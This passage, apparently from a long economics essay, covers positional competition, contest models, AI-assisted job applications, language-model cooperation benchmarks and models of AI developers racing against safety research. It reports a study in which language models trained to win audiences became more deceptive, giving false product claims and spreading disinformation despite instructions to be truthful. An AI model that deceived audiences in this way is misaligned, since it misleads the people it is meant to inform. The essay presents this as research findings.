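The winners were no happier either, so this is only weak evidence against Luttmer. If a happiness measure shows no effect of eight months' income on the people who receive it, it can hardly show that their neighbours don't mind. Both groups may have adjusted within six months. People may also resent luck less than a colleague's higher salary.

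The spending is better evidence for Frank's view, although the neighbours may have had other motives. Seeing a builder at work next door may remind a household that its own roof needs repair. A Canadian study by Sumit Agarwal, Vyacheslav Mikhed and Barry Scholnick (2020) suggests that some of the spending does harm. The larger a lottery prize was, the more the winner's neighbours borrowed afterwards and the more of them went bankrupt. A neighbour's gain can therefore harm people who report no envy in surveys.

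### Paying to make others poorer

Someone who pays to destroy another person's money is acting on an unpleasant feeling, which goes further than admitting to it. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested whether people would do this in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). They put just over a hundred people into groups of four, let them win money by betting, and gave some of them an unearned advantage. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money anonymously, at a price that varied between sessions from 2 to 25 pence per pound destroyed. Nearly two-thirds of the players did so, and together they destroyed about half the money.

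Russell's formula shows how much envy and pride this implies. Suppose a player has no affection for her victim, cares only about money, and has envy and pride that add up to k. If she pays p pounds to destroy one pound of the victim's money, she loses (1 + k)p in utility and gains k, so burning is worthwhile if k is greater than p/(1 − p). At 2 pence, k needs to be only just over 0.02, which is very little. At 25 pence, k must exceed a third. Zizzo and Oswald found that a higher price reduced burning less than proportionately, so many players seem to have had more than very slight envy or pride.

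Players may also have had motives other than envy. Many, especially disadvantaged ones, burned more of the money of people who hadn't earned it, which looks more like a protest against unfairness. Others may have expected to be victims and retaliated in advance. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) paired players so that neither had any reason to fear retaliation. Players destroyed some of their partner's money in almost 40% of decisions when the victim couldn't tell whether a person or chance was responsible, but in fewer than 10% when the victim could tell. Neither player started with an unfair advantage, so mischief may explain some of this. Laboratory players also have little else to do, and the sums are small.

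The experiments show that many people are capable of what Russell calls negative altruism, but they provide little evidence of how often it affects high-stakes decisions.

### The sceptics and the many ladders

The psychologist Todd Kashdan and the economist Daniel Klein answered Frank in *Assume the Positional* (2006). They thought he had treated people's concern for position as fixed and had too little evidence that it causes large losses. People differ in how much they compare themselves with others, and they can learn to do it less. Kashdan and Klein worried that policies designed around envy would encourage it by treating it as normal.

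The first part of this has some support. In the survey behind *Money and Success*, people whose parents had often compared them with their siblings were more concerned with their position as adults. This suggests that upbringing affects how much people care about their position, although competitive parents might also pass on this concern in other ways. Russell similarly thinks that people absorb some of their preferences from the people around them. The survey also found that people compared themselves more with friends than with their parents, and least with their siblings.

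If concern for rank can change, an AI could reduce the conflict between people's preferences by persuading them to care less about rank. Russell warns against machines that gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. People who wish they weren't envious might welcome the help, but a machine that changed everyone without asking would go further than one that ignored their envy when adding up their preferences.

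In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank accepts that it is sensible to teach children not to worry about others' incomes, but replies that the harm goes beyond bad feelings. Other people's spending imposes large, tangible costs on those who can't easily avoid them, such as families bidding for houses near good schools. Kashdan and Klein's argument is therefore stronger against positional competition that comes from taste than against competition that comes from scarcity.

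The same is true of the argument that people can choose among many status ladders. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that self-esteem would be less unequal in a society with no agreed ranking of the qualities that matter. One person could care about chess and another about gardening, and both could think well of themselves. Only 10% of people can be in the top tenth of a single ladder, but if there are ten ladders and people's places on them are unrelated, about 65% will be in the top tenth of at least one.

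People's positions on different status ladders are often related, because money, health and education help with many of them. People also aren't entirely free to choose which ladders matter to them. Learning their colleagues' salaries made the low-paid employees in California less satisfied on average, even though they could have taken comfort in being good parents or good gardeners. A ladder also has to matter to other people, since few people can feel distinguished in a contest nobody else has noticed. And high standing in a pursuit such as chess doesn't help anyone outbid richer buyers for scarce goods such as houses by the sea.

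### Positional goods under abundance

Capable AI would make many goods cheaper, but people would probably still compete for relative standing. Russell projects a tenfold rise in world output, and he notes that output per person also grew tenfold between 1820 and 2010. People in rich countries kept competing for position during that growth, even as they stopped competing for many things they had once lacked.

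Land shows why the effect of growth is hard to predict. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger (2017) collected house prices for 14 rich countries since 1870. Inflation-adjusted prices were roughly flat until the middle of the twentieth century, even though incomes grew a great deal. Prices then rose strongly, and higher land prices explain about 80% of the increase. One likely reason for the flat period is that railways and cars opened up cheap land within reach of cities. AI might have a similar effect if self-driving cars made long journeys less tiresome or remote work made them unnecessary. Without a change of this kind, extra income mostly bids up the price of the same plots. If a hundred households want the ten houses that overlook a bay, making every household ten times richer won't change which ten live there.

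The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued more generally in 2017 that as machines make some things very cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth depends increasingly on whatever is essential but hard to improve. That could increase the share of income spent on positional goods such as land, but it might not, because people can also respond to higher land prices by taking smaller plots and spending the money on something else.

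Human attention has a firmer limit, because nobody has more than 24 hours a day. An AI tutor or companion could replace some of it, but then attention from a person might itself become a mark of distinction. Machines also can't create more high ranks or old paintings. Drissen points out that only works by Rembrandt's own hand count as Rembrandts, so a perfect machine-made copy wouldn't add to the supply.

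AI may also change who wins these contests. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if machines can replace human labour, income will go mainly to the owners of capital and inequality will grow. In that case, people without inherited wealth might be unable to earn a house by the sea. Fewer people might then exhaust themselves competing for such houses, but only because they would have no chance of getting one.

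Abundance would not necessarily reduce the share of income wasted either. In the earlier example of Frank's argument, competing cost Alice and Bob the equivalent of about 6% of their income. If each had 1,000 to spend instead of 100, they would be much better off, but competing would still cost them the same share.

### Evidence that would settle the size of the effect

The 6% figure assumes that Alice and Bob compare only their visible goods, which the surveys leave in doubt. The Costa Rican results suggest that people may also compare unseen goods, such as insurance, to some degree. If Alice and Bob compare unseen goods half as keenly as visible ones, they spend 57 out of 100 on visible goods instead of 67, and the loss falls from about 6% of income to about 1%. Frank's argument therefore depends on how much more people compare some goods than others, and a measure of how much they care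 about rank overall isn't enough to test it. To measure that difference, researchers would have to offer a representative sample real choices between better cars, safer cars and longer holidays, and vary what the participants' neighbours receive.

A second experiment could resolve the conflict between Luttmer's results and the Dutch lottery. Researchers would give large sums to randomly chosen households, varying the share from a few in some towns to nearly all in others, and follow everyone for several years. Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in western Kenya, where more than 10,000 poor households received about $1,000 each in an experiment covering 653 villages. Households that received nothing also spent more, partly because the recipients bought from local businesses. Any envy they felt would have been mixed with this material gain, so a version in a rich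 country would have to track local wages and prices as well as happiness.

Researchers could also tell some participants that the money was given out by lottery and others that it rewarded past work. If resentment appeared only in the second group, or only when the reward seemed undeserved, much of what looks like a concern for rank would be a concern for fairness. Researchers could test the role of scarcity by adding places at the best local schools. Parents who wanted a good education for their children would then bid less for nearby houses, while parents who wanted to outrank their neighbours would keep bidding as much as before.

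## Whether personal AI systems make contests more wasteful

People now use AI assistants to compete for jobs and other scarce places. An assistant that writes a good cover letter in seconds could reduce waste by saving each applicant work, but applicants can also use the time they save to compete harder. In the simplest model of a contest, these two effects cancel out exactly.

### The standard contest model

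The model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. It treats a contest as a lottery in which effort buys tickets. There are n equal entrants, the prize is worth V to each of them, and a unit of effort costs c. An entrant's chance of winning is his or her share of everybody's effort. Someone who makes an effort of x, when the total is X, can therefore expect

Vx/X − cx

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by V(X − x)/X² and costs c, so each entrant adds effort until the two are equal. Because the entrants are alike, X is n times x, which gives

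x = (n − 1)V/(cn²)

Each entrant spends c times x, so together they spend (n − 1)V/n, which doesn't depend on the cost of effort, c. For a prize of 100, two entrants spend a total of 50 and ten spend a total of 90. After subtracting this spending, each entrant can expect to gain 25 if there are two entrants and 1 if there are ten. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a more general formula that yields the same figures in this standard case.

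### Cheaper effort, more entrants and one-sided help

If an assistant halves everyone's cost of effort, everyone puts in twice as much effort. Two applicants who each put in 25 units of effort at a cost of 1 per unit now put in 50 units at 0.5 per unit. Each still spends 25, and their chances are still even.

AI can also bring in more entrants, for instance by finding vacancies that people would have missed. If it turns a contest between two people into a contest among ten, spending rises from 50 to 90. But total spending need not rise if the cost of applying was what kept people out. If filling in the forms costs 4, people enter as long as they expect to recover that cost, so there are five entrants, who spend 20 on forms and 80 on effort. If AI cuts the cost of the forms to 1, there are ten entrants, who spend 10 on forms and 90 on effort. The total is 100 both times, because entrants were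 already spending as much as the prize was worth.

An applicant gains if only she has the assistant. If it halves her costs, she wins two-thirds of the time and can expect 44, while her rival can expect 11. Total spending falls from 50 to 44 because the rival competes less hard. One-sided help is therefore a little less wasteful than an even contest, but it is unfair, and the advantage doesn't last if the rival can get the same assistant.

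| Expected result for each applicant | Neither uses the assistant | Only one uses it | Both use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is free | 25 and 25 | 44 for the user, 11 for the other | 25 and 25 |
| The assistant costs 10 | 25 and 25 | 34 for the user, 11 for the other | 15 and 15 |

With a fee of 10, the applicants face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two students did with coaching, so both subscribe and each ends with 15 instead of 25.

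### When the last hour is the hardest

The cost of effort drops out of the result only because the model assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. People usually find the tenth hour of work harder than the first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that when cost is proportional to effort raised to the power γ, n entrants competing for a prize worth V together spend (n − 1)V/(γn). If γ is 2, so that doubling effort quadruples its cost, two entrants together spend 25 on a prize of 100 instead of 50.

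This suggests that AI could increase waste even without adding contestants. Tiredness limits how hard people compete, but it doesn't limit computers. If an assistant makes the hundredth draft as easy to produce as the first, γ falls from 2 towards 1 and spending doubles.

*Search Contests* (2026) models something close to asking a chatbot for many drafts. Each contestant keeps paying for new tries until one is good enough to submit. Competition raises the standard until total spending equals the prize, whatever a try costs. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each makes 50 tries on average if a try costs 1, and 500 if it costs 0.1.

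### What the effort does for other people

These models treat effort as worthless except for winning. In practice, effort often has useful by-products. For example, a lawyer's research can help the judge reach a better decision. Effort can also burden the people who have to read what the contestants produce.

Suppose each unit of effort benefits the public by 0.6. If a unit costs 1 and two entrants together make 50 units, they spend 50 and the public gains 30, a net loss of 20. If AI halves the cost and each unit is as useful as before, they make 100 units for the same 50 and the public gains 60, a net gain of 10. But if each unit also takes up reader time worth 0.7, doubling the number of units raises the net loss from 55 to 60. Extra effort helps only if its benefit to other people is greater than the burden of dealing with it.

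The entrants in Tullock's model are also equally good, so it doesn't matter who wins. Employers and universities hold contests partly to find out who is best, and effort can reveal this if it comes more easily to able people. Economists call such effort a signal. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that AI can make signals more expensive overall while making each unit cheaper.

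For example, an employer wants to tell strong applicants from weak ones, and being taken for a strong applicant is worth 100 units of effort. Writing by hand, a weak applicant needs 10 units of effort for each unit of polish, and a strong one needs 5. The strong applicant has to submit 10 units of polish, because a weak one won't spend more than 100 units of effort to imitate her. This takes her 50 units of effort. With AI, each unit of polish takes the weak applicant 4 units of effort and the strong one 3. Deterring imitation now requires 25 units of polish, so the strong applicant spends 75 units of effort instead of 50, while the employer learns the same thing as before.

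The signal became more expensive because AI helped the weak applicant more than the strong one. If it had halved both applicants' costs, the strong applicant would have produced twice as much polish for the same 50, as in Tullock's model. Vaccari also finds that AI companies can profit from this imbalance by improving their tools for weaker applicants, which makes stronger applicants buy more help to stay ahead.

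### Job applications

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, tested writing help on 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half got a tool that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles. It was much less capable than a modern chatbot, but employers were 8% more likely to hire the people who had it, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 13%.

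Employers were equally satisfied with their hires from each group, rating them about 8.84 out of ten. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing helps employers see what applicants can do. If so, the tool did more than help some applicants get ahead of others.

But the experiment can't show how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other workers. Suppose each half would have got 1,000 jobs without the tool, and the people who had it took 40 jobs from those who didn't. The groups would then get 1,040 and 960 jobs, a difference of about 8%, even though total hiring hadn't changed. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge they "cannot speak to crowd-out effects". They expect these to be small, because newcomers compete with established workers as well as with each other. But a job that goes to a newcomer instead of an established worker is also a transfer, even if it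 is a welcome one.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a whole market instead. They examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They used a language model to score each application from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it was tailored to the job.

| Averages on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
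|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Score for the application | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raised an applicant's chances as much as a clearly better score | $26 | $15 |

("Clearly better" means one standard deviation higher. The later figures for time, score and price come from jobs posted after late March 2024.)

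After ChatGPT, each application took about a quarter less time, but each job received more than twice as many. Applicants' total time per job therefore rose from about 43 minutes to 68. The estimate is rough because Galdin and Silbert have usable times for only 70% of applications, and the market may have changed for other reasons. Tullock's model doesn't fully explain the increase, since 29 entrants would already put in effort worth 97% of the prize. Still, there is no sign that faster writing reduced total effort.

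The extra applications don't seem to have helped employers fill jobs, since the share of jobs filled fell by 3%. Employers also left a larger share of applications unread, which limited their own work but wasted the effort of more applicants.

Applications also became a weaker signal of who would do the job well. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on an application produced a better-tailored one and were more likely to do the job well if hired. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, better-tailored ones tended to take less time, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

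To estimate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. The total gain to workers and employers fell by 1%, even though nobody spent any time writing. In this market, then, the benefit of written applications had slightly outweighed the effort of writing them, because they helped able workers get hired.

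The simulation makes the extreme assumption that AI leaves applications completely uninformative, whereas employers still paid some attention to them in 2024. The loss is also small, and employers may find other ways to judge applicants. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that when applicants differ widely in how well they can manipulate their submissions, the best rule comes close to ignoring the submissions and relying on qualifications and work history. On Freelancer.com, though, these characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers would learn more from a supervised work trial, but they would have to pay for it.

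More recent studies have reached similar conclusions. Vaccari cites 2026 work by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, who found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, and by Jungbauer, who showed that applications can improve while matches between people and jobs get worse.

Similar problems could arise in university admissions, where Galdin and Silbert cite evidence that essays help show how good an applicant is. Because a lawsuit usually has two sides, the contest models instead imply that cheaper legal work needn't increase what they spend on one case, but it may lead people to bring more cases. In academic peer review, unpaid referees do much of the work created by extra submissions, and authors have little reason to take that work into account.

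### Winning an audience

In contests for customers, votes or attention, more effort can also mean more deception. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news. Another language model played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience would say about each version.

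Training made the messages more persuasive. It also made them more harmful in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The direction is worrying and fairly consistent, but most of the changes are small in absolute terms.

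The audience was simulated too, although El and Zou checked one result with people. In 56% of 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's. That supports the finding about persuasion in sales, but the comparisons didn't test whether people would reward false claims about politics or news.

The experiment also doesn't separate competition from persuasion. A monopolist that trained a model to sell more might get the same exaggerations, so the study would need a version without a rival to show that competition makes models less truthful. Competition does give every side a reason to use such a model. If both candidates in an election trained one, their chances would return to even, but voters would still face the extra false claims. For Qwen, disinformation in campaign statements rose from 5.7% to about 7%.

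### When AI agents make the choices

So far, people have decided whether to compete and used AI to help them do it. If people let AI agents decide instead, the agents might avoid contests that leave everyone worse off. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 language models would choose in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn risks from a public database of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice.

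The models reached the outcome with the highest total benefit in 61% of cases overall, and in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The averages hide very large differences:

| Share of cases with the best joint outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
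| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaves much like a self-interested player who trusts its rival. It competes when competing is better for it whatever the rival does, and holds back when mutual restraint is best for both. Claude Opus 4.5 seems more altruistic but less trusting. An altruist may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the rival does, if she loses less than the rival gains, but in an assurance game, cooperating alone may help nobody.

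A low score isn't always a fault, because in a prisoner's dilemma an assistant that is loyal to one user should advise competing, just as the students' assistants recommended coaching. A minister who limited his weapons while the rival kept arming would get his worst outcome. Each model in the main test played against a copy of itself, so a cooperative model never played against an uncooperative one. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Playing against a copy is still realistic when two rivals use the same popular assistant.

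The models' choices depended heavily on how the problem was worded. Adding explicit numbers to the stories made the models choose the best joint outcome about 11 points less often in the two games where incentives conflict. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models competed in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Much of their restraint therefore seems to depend on a description that makes the stakes clear. A request to improve a cover letter doesn't do that, because it doesn't mention that thousands of other people are asking for the same thing.

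Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ran a similar test with six recent models and four games described by their payoffs. Without any help, all six competed throughout, including those that don't reason step by step before answering. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four ways of making cooperation pay:

- playing repeatedly with the same partner;
- changing partners but showing each player the other's record;
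- letting a mediator act for anyone who delegates to it;
- letting players sign contracts that tie payments to their actions.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Repetition was much less effective when the models faced a variety of partners. Selection for high individual payoffs, which would normally favour players who compete, increased cooperation once these arrangements were in place. These results are encouraging for the kind of bargaining by AI agents that Krier and others propose, though the models were given trustworthy mediators and enforceable contracts and did not have to establish them.

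Cobben and colleagues also found that a mediator helped most, improving results by 31 points, while binding agreements added only 3. Their agreements fixed players' actions, whereas the contracts in *CoopEval* changed the payoffs. In the game of Chicken, where each side wants the other to give way and a clash is worst for both, the agreements did harm. Once a model read that the other side would give way, it often went straight ahead, and clashes rose from 6% to 38%.

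Other recent tests had mixed results. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three models cooperated almost all the time in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% when it could see one past round to 25% when it could see 80. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some of the more capable models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves, even when instructed to cooperate. Very small rewards for helping were enough to change this. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models that reason before answering base their choices more on what their partner has done. More intelligent agents aren't reliably more or less cooperative, so people can't count on better models to avoid wasteful contests on their own.

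### Testing whole markets

An experiment that gives AI help to random individuals can't show whether the help makes a contest more or less wasteful, because one person's gain may be another's loss. Researchers would have to randomise whole contests. For example, a job website could offer an assistant to nobody in some cities, to a tenth of applicants in others, and to everyone in the rest. If applicants with the assistant did better where few had it, but total hiring and the quality of matches were no higher where everyone had it than where nobody did, the benefit would be purely positional.

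The researchers would also have to measure the time applicants spend, the computing they use, and the hours employers spend reading. There would be a net gain if better matches and any useful by-products were worth more than the change in time and computing. There could be a net loss even if every applicant liked the assistant and would be worse off giving it up alone. Follow-up over a year or two would be important because employers may replace cover letters with work trials, which could make the contest fairer but use more resources.

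To study persuasion, researchers could give a trained model to neither, one or both of the competitors in a real advertising contest, then test what the audience believes. If giving it to both left sales unchanged but customers knew less about the products, the contest would have become more harmful. The most useful test of agents would let real applicants choose between an assistant that always competes and one that holds back when the rival's assistant can be verified to do the same. If most people chose the second, assistants could reduce waste without anyone overruling their users.

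## Whether rival AI developers can hold back without an enforcer

No one sets the rules for all AI developers the way a job website can for its applicants, least of all for developers in different countries. Without an enforcer, each developer will slow down only if it finds that worthwhile, given what it expects the others to do. Economists have worked out when this is possible in theory, and experimenters have begun to test how people behave in such a race. The developers' own conduct in 2026 is also evidence, though harder to interpret.

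### Two firms that can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that risk losing all their future profits in a disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Each firm's speed can range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, disaster arrives at a constant rate, λ, while the leader is ahead, no matter by how much. A firm's profits grow at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's, where α > β, and both firms discount future profits at a rate r.

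Suppose the firms are tied and exactly level with safety research. If both pace, which here means going at speed g for ever, their profits grow at g(α − β) without danger. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster. For each unit of current annual profit, pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

and racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

The risk of disaster works like a higher discount rate, because next year's profits are worth less if there may be no next year. Pacing is worth more than racing when

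λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. It is 10% a year if α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, as in the earlier example of these two firms. If r is 0.3, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth 6.7 if the risk is 5% a year, but only 4 if the risk is 15%.

A risk of 5% a year adds up to almost 40% over ten years. These two firms would accept that risk even if they trusted each other completely, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else. Below the 10% threshold, neither firm wants to promise to slow down, so there is no promise to enforce, and outsiders who want a slowdown would have to impose it.

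### Why watching makes the difference

The more interesting case is a risk of 15%, where both firms would gain from pacing. Suppose first that each has to choose one speed for ever without seeing the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider this version, but their profit formula gives the values:

| Value to each firm at a risk of 15% a year | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 for the firm, 5 for the rival | 2 for the firm, 10 for the rival |
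| Firm races | 10 for the firm, 2 for the rival | 4 for the firm, 4 for the rival |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms end with 4 when they could have had 5.

But the firms in the actual model see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. A firm that starts to race can't collect the 10, because its rival notices at once and races too. The firm that raced first ends with 4 instead of the 5 it would have got by pacing. The rival's threat to race is believable because racing is its best reply to a firm that races. Pacing is therefore stable without a contract, a court or a regulator. Racing is also stable, so the ability to watch and respond turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

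| Risk of disaster from racing | Which do both firms prefer? | What is stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 10% to 25% | Pacing | Either |
| Above 25% | Pacing | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The upper cutoff applies to a firm with a small lead. It is (1 − g)α, the growth the firm gives up by slowing down alone. Danger depends only on the leading firm's capability, so the leader can keep everyone safe for a while by advancing no faster than safety research. Above 25%, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival will catch up and keep racing.

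In this version, whenever both firms would gain from pacing, the threat of a race is enough to sustain it. A firm that races always gets at least the value of mutual racing, because a slower rival only raises its profits and can't add to the danger. Pacing therefore fails if it is worth less than mutual racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a wider class of profit functions.

This is encouraging for voluntary restraint, but in the model it holds only under certain conditions. If the leading firms have already passed the safe level, they must pause until safety research catches up, and while they wait their profits stay flat and they remain exposed to disaster. At a risk of 15%, both firms in the example prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is shorter than about a year. A developer that thinks safety research is many years behind may therefore be less willing to wait than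 one that thinks the gap is small.

Besides reducing danger, faster safety research makes pacing more attractive to the firms. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they give up less growth by pacing, so the threshold at which they prefer pacing falls from 10% to 4%. Governments could therefore make voluntary pacing more likely by funding safety research, even without regulating the firms.

The form of cooperation that suits the firms best is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that under certain conditions, which the example meets at a risk of 15%, two firms can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing steadily. Taking turns would expose customers and bystanders to danger that steady pacing avoids.

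### What firms can't see

Developers usually know what their rivals have released, but not what they are running internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that see each other's capabilities only after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can race undetected during that delay. If the delay is a year, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to six months of progress at full speed before its rival responds. It keeps that lead because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

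Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives in the example:

| Risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 4.6 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy thus creates the trap that was missing before. With a one-year delay, two firms facing a risk of between 10% and about 13% would both gain from pacing but couldn't sustain it. The range is fairly narrow in this example, which suggests that a delay of a few months wouldn't ruin an agreement between firms that took the danger seriously, though it would matter more if they thought the danger only just justified slowing down.

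Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators reveal their internal progress. This seems to conflict with earlier models of AI races, in which rivals who learn they are close may cut more corners. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to punish a rival that breaks an agreement, which is impossible in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model because teams choose their precautions only once. Evaluators might provide most of the benefit at less risk by reporting only whether a developer has exceeded an agreed pace, not how capable its models are.

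The model with hidden capabilities also assumes that a system creates no danger until its owner releases it. That is hard to believe after July's attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased AI model. If secret systems are dangerous, a cheater faces the risk before it earns any profit, which makes cheating less attractive, but everyone else faces the risk too, without knowing that anyone has cheated.

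### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simpler race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a technology company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

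A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round then had a probability p of losing both the prize and all earlier earnings. For a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds, the probability was p/2. The loser did not face this risk. Fernández Domingos and Han set p at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

An average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe each earn 1 point per round and 50 for the tie, for a total of 59. Two who always choose Unsafe each earn 2 points per round and 50 for the tie, for a total of 68 if they avoid a setback. If p is the probability of a setback, each can expect 68(1 − p) points.

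| Expected points | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, one always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 10% | 59 and 59 | 109.4 for the Unsafe player, 5.4 for the other | 61.2 and 61.2 |
| p is 60% | 59 and 59 | 48.6 for the Unsafe player, 5.4 for the other | 27.2 and 27.2 |
| p is 90% | 59 and 59 | 12.2 for the Unsafe player, 5.4 for the other | 6.8 and 6.8 |

At the 10% level, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is no dilemma. A dilemma arises only when p exceeds about 13%, as it does at the two higher levels. Even at those levels, players who stick to one policy face an assurance game, because the best reply to a Safe rival is to be Safe too. They would face a prisoner's dilemma if p were between about 13% and 51%, but the experiment has no level in that range.

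Players who can vary their choices have a stronger temptation to play Unsafe. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even at the 90% level, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to be more careful at the 90% level than at the 60% level, and people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble predicted almost nothing about how they played.

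The researchers added the 10% level later, and participants at that level chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But 69% of the participants at the 10% level were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% level, and the difference is no longer significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

The researchers found more striking results in exploratory analyses of 338 participants, which they chose after their hypotheses had failed. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Some of this probably reflects differences between pairs, since two reckless players will both choose Unsafe often without reacting to each other. When the analysis accounts for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, the estimated effect of the rival's last move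 falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind made players more likely to choose Unsafe mainly after rounds in which both had chosen Safe, and that estimate is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, falling behind if anything made another Unsafe choice less likely. The rules may also explain part of the result, because a player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the extra points without risking a setback. That choice would make sense even for a player with no fear of falling behind.

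Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal. They also acknowledge that each player risked only their own earnings, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both firms. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that people in a race respond more to their rival than to the size of the danger. If developers do the same, one visible lapse could lead to others, even when the danger is well known.

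### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, the average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest. Its choices fit the change in payoffs much better than people's choices did.

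When Pham and colleagues' instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk instead of averse to it, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference, but the two results aren't quite comparable because the researchers measured people's attitudes and assigned the models theirs.

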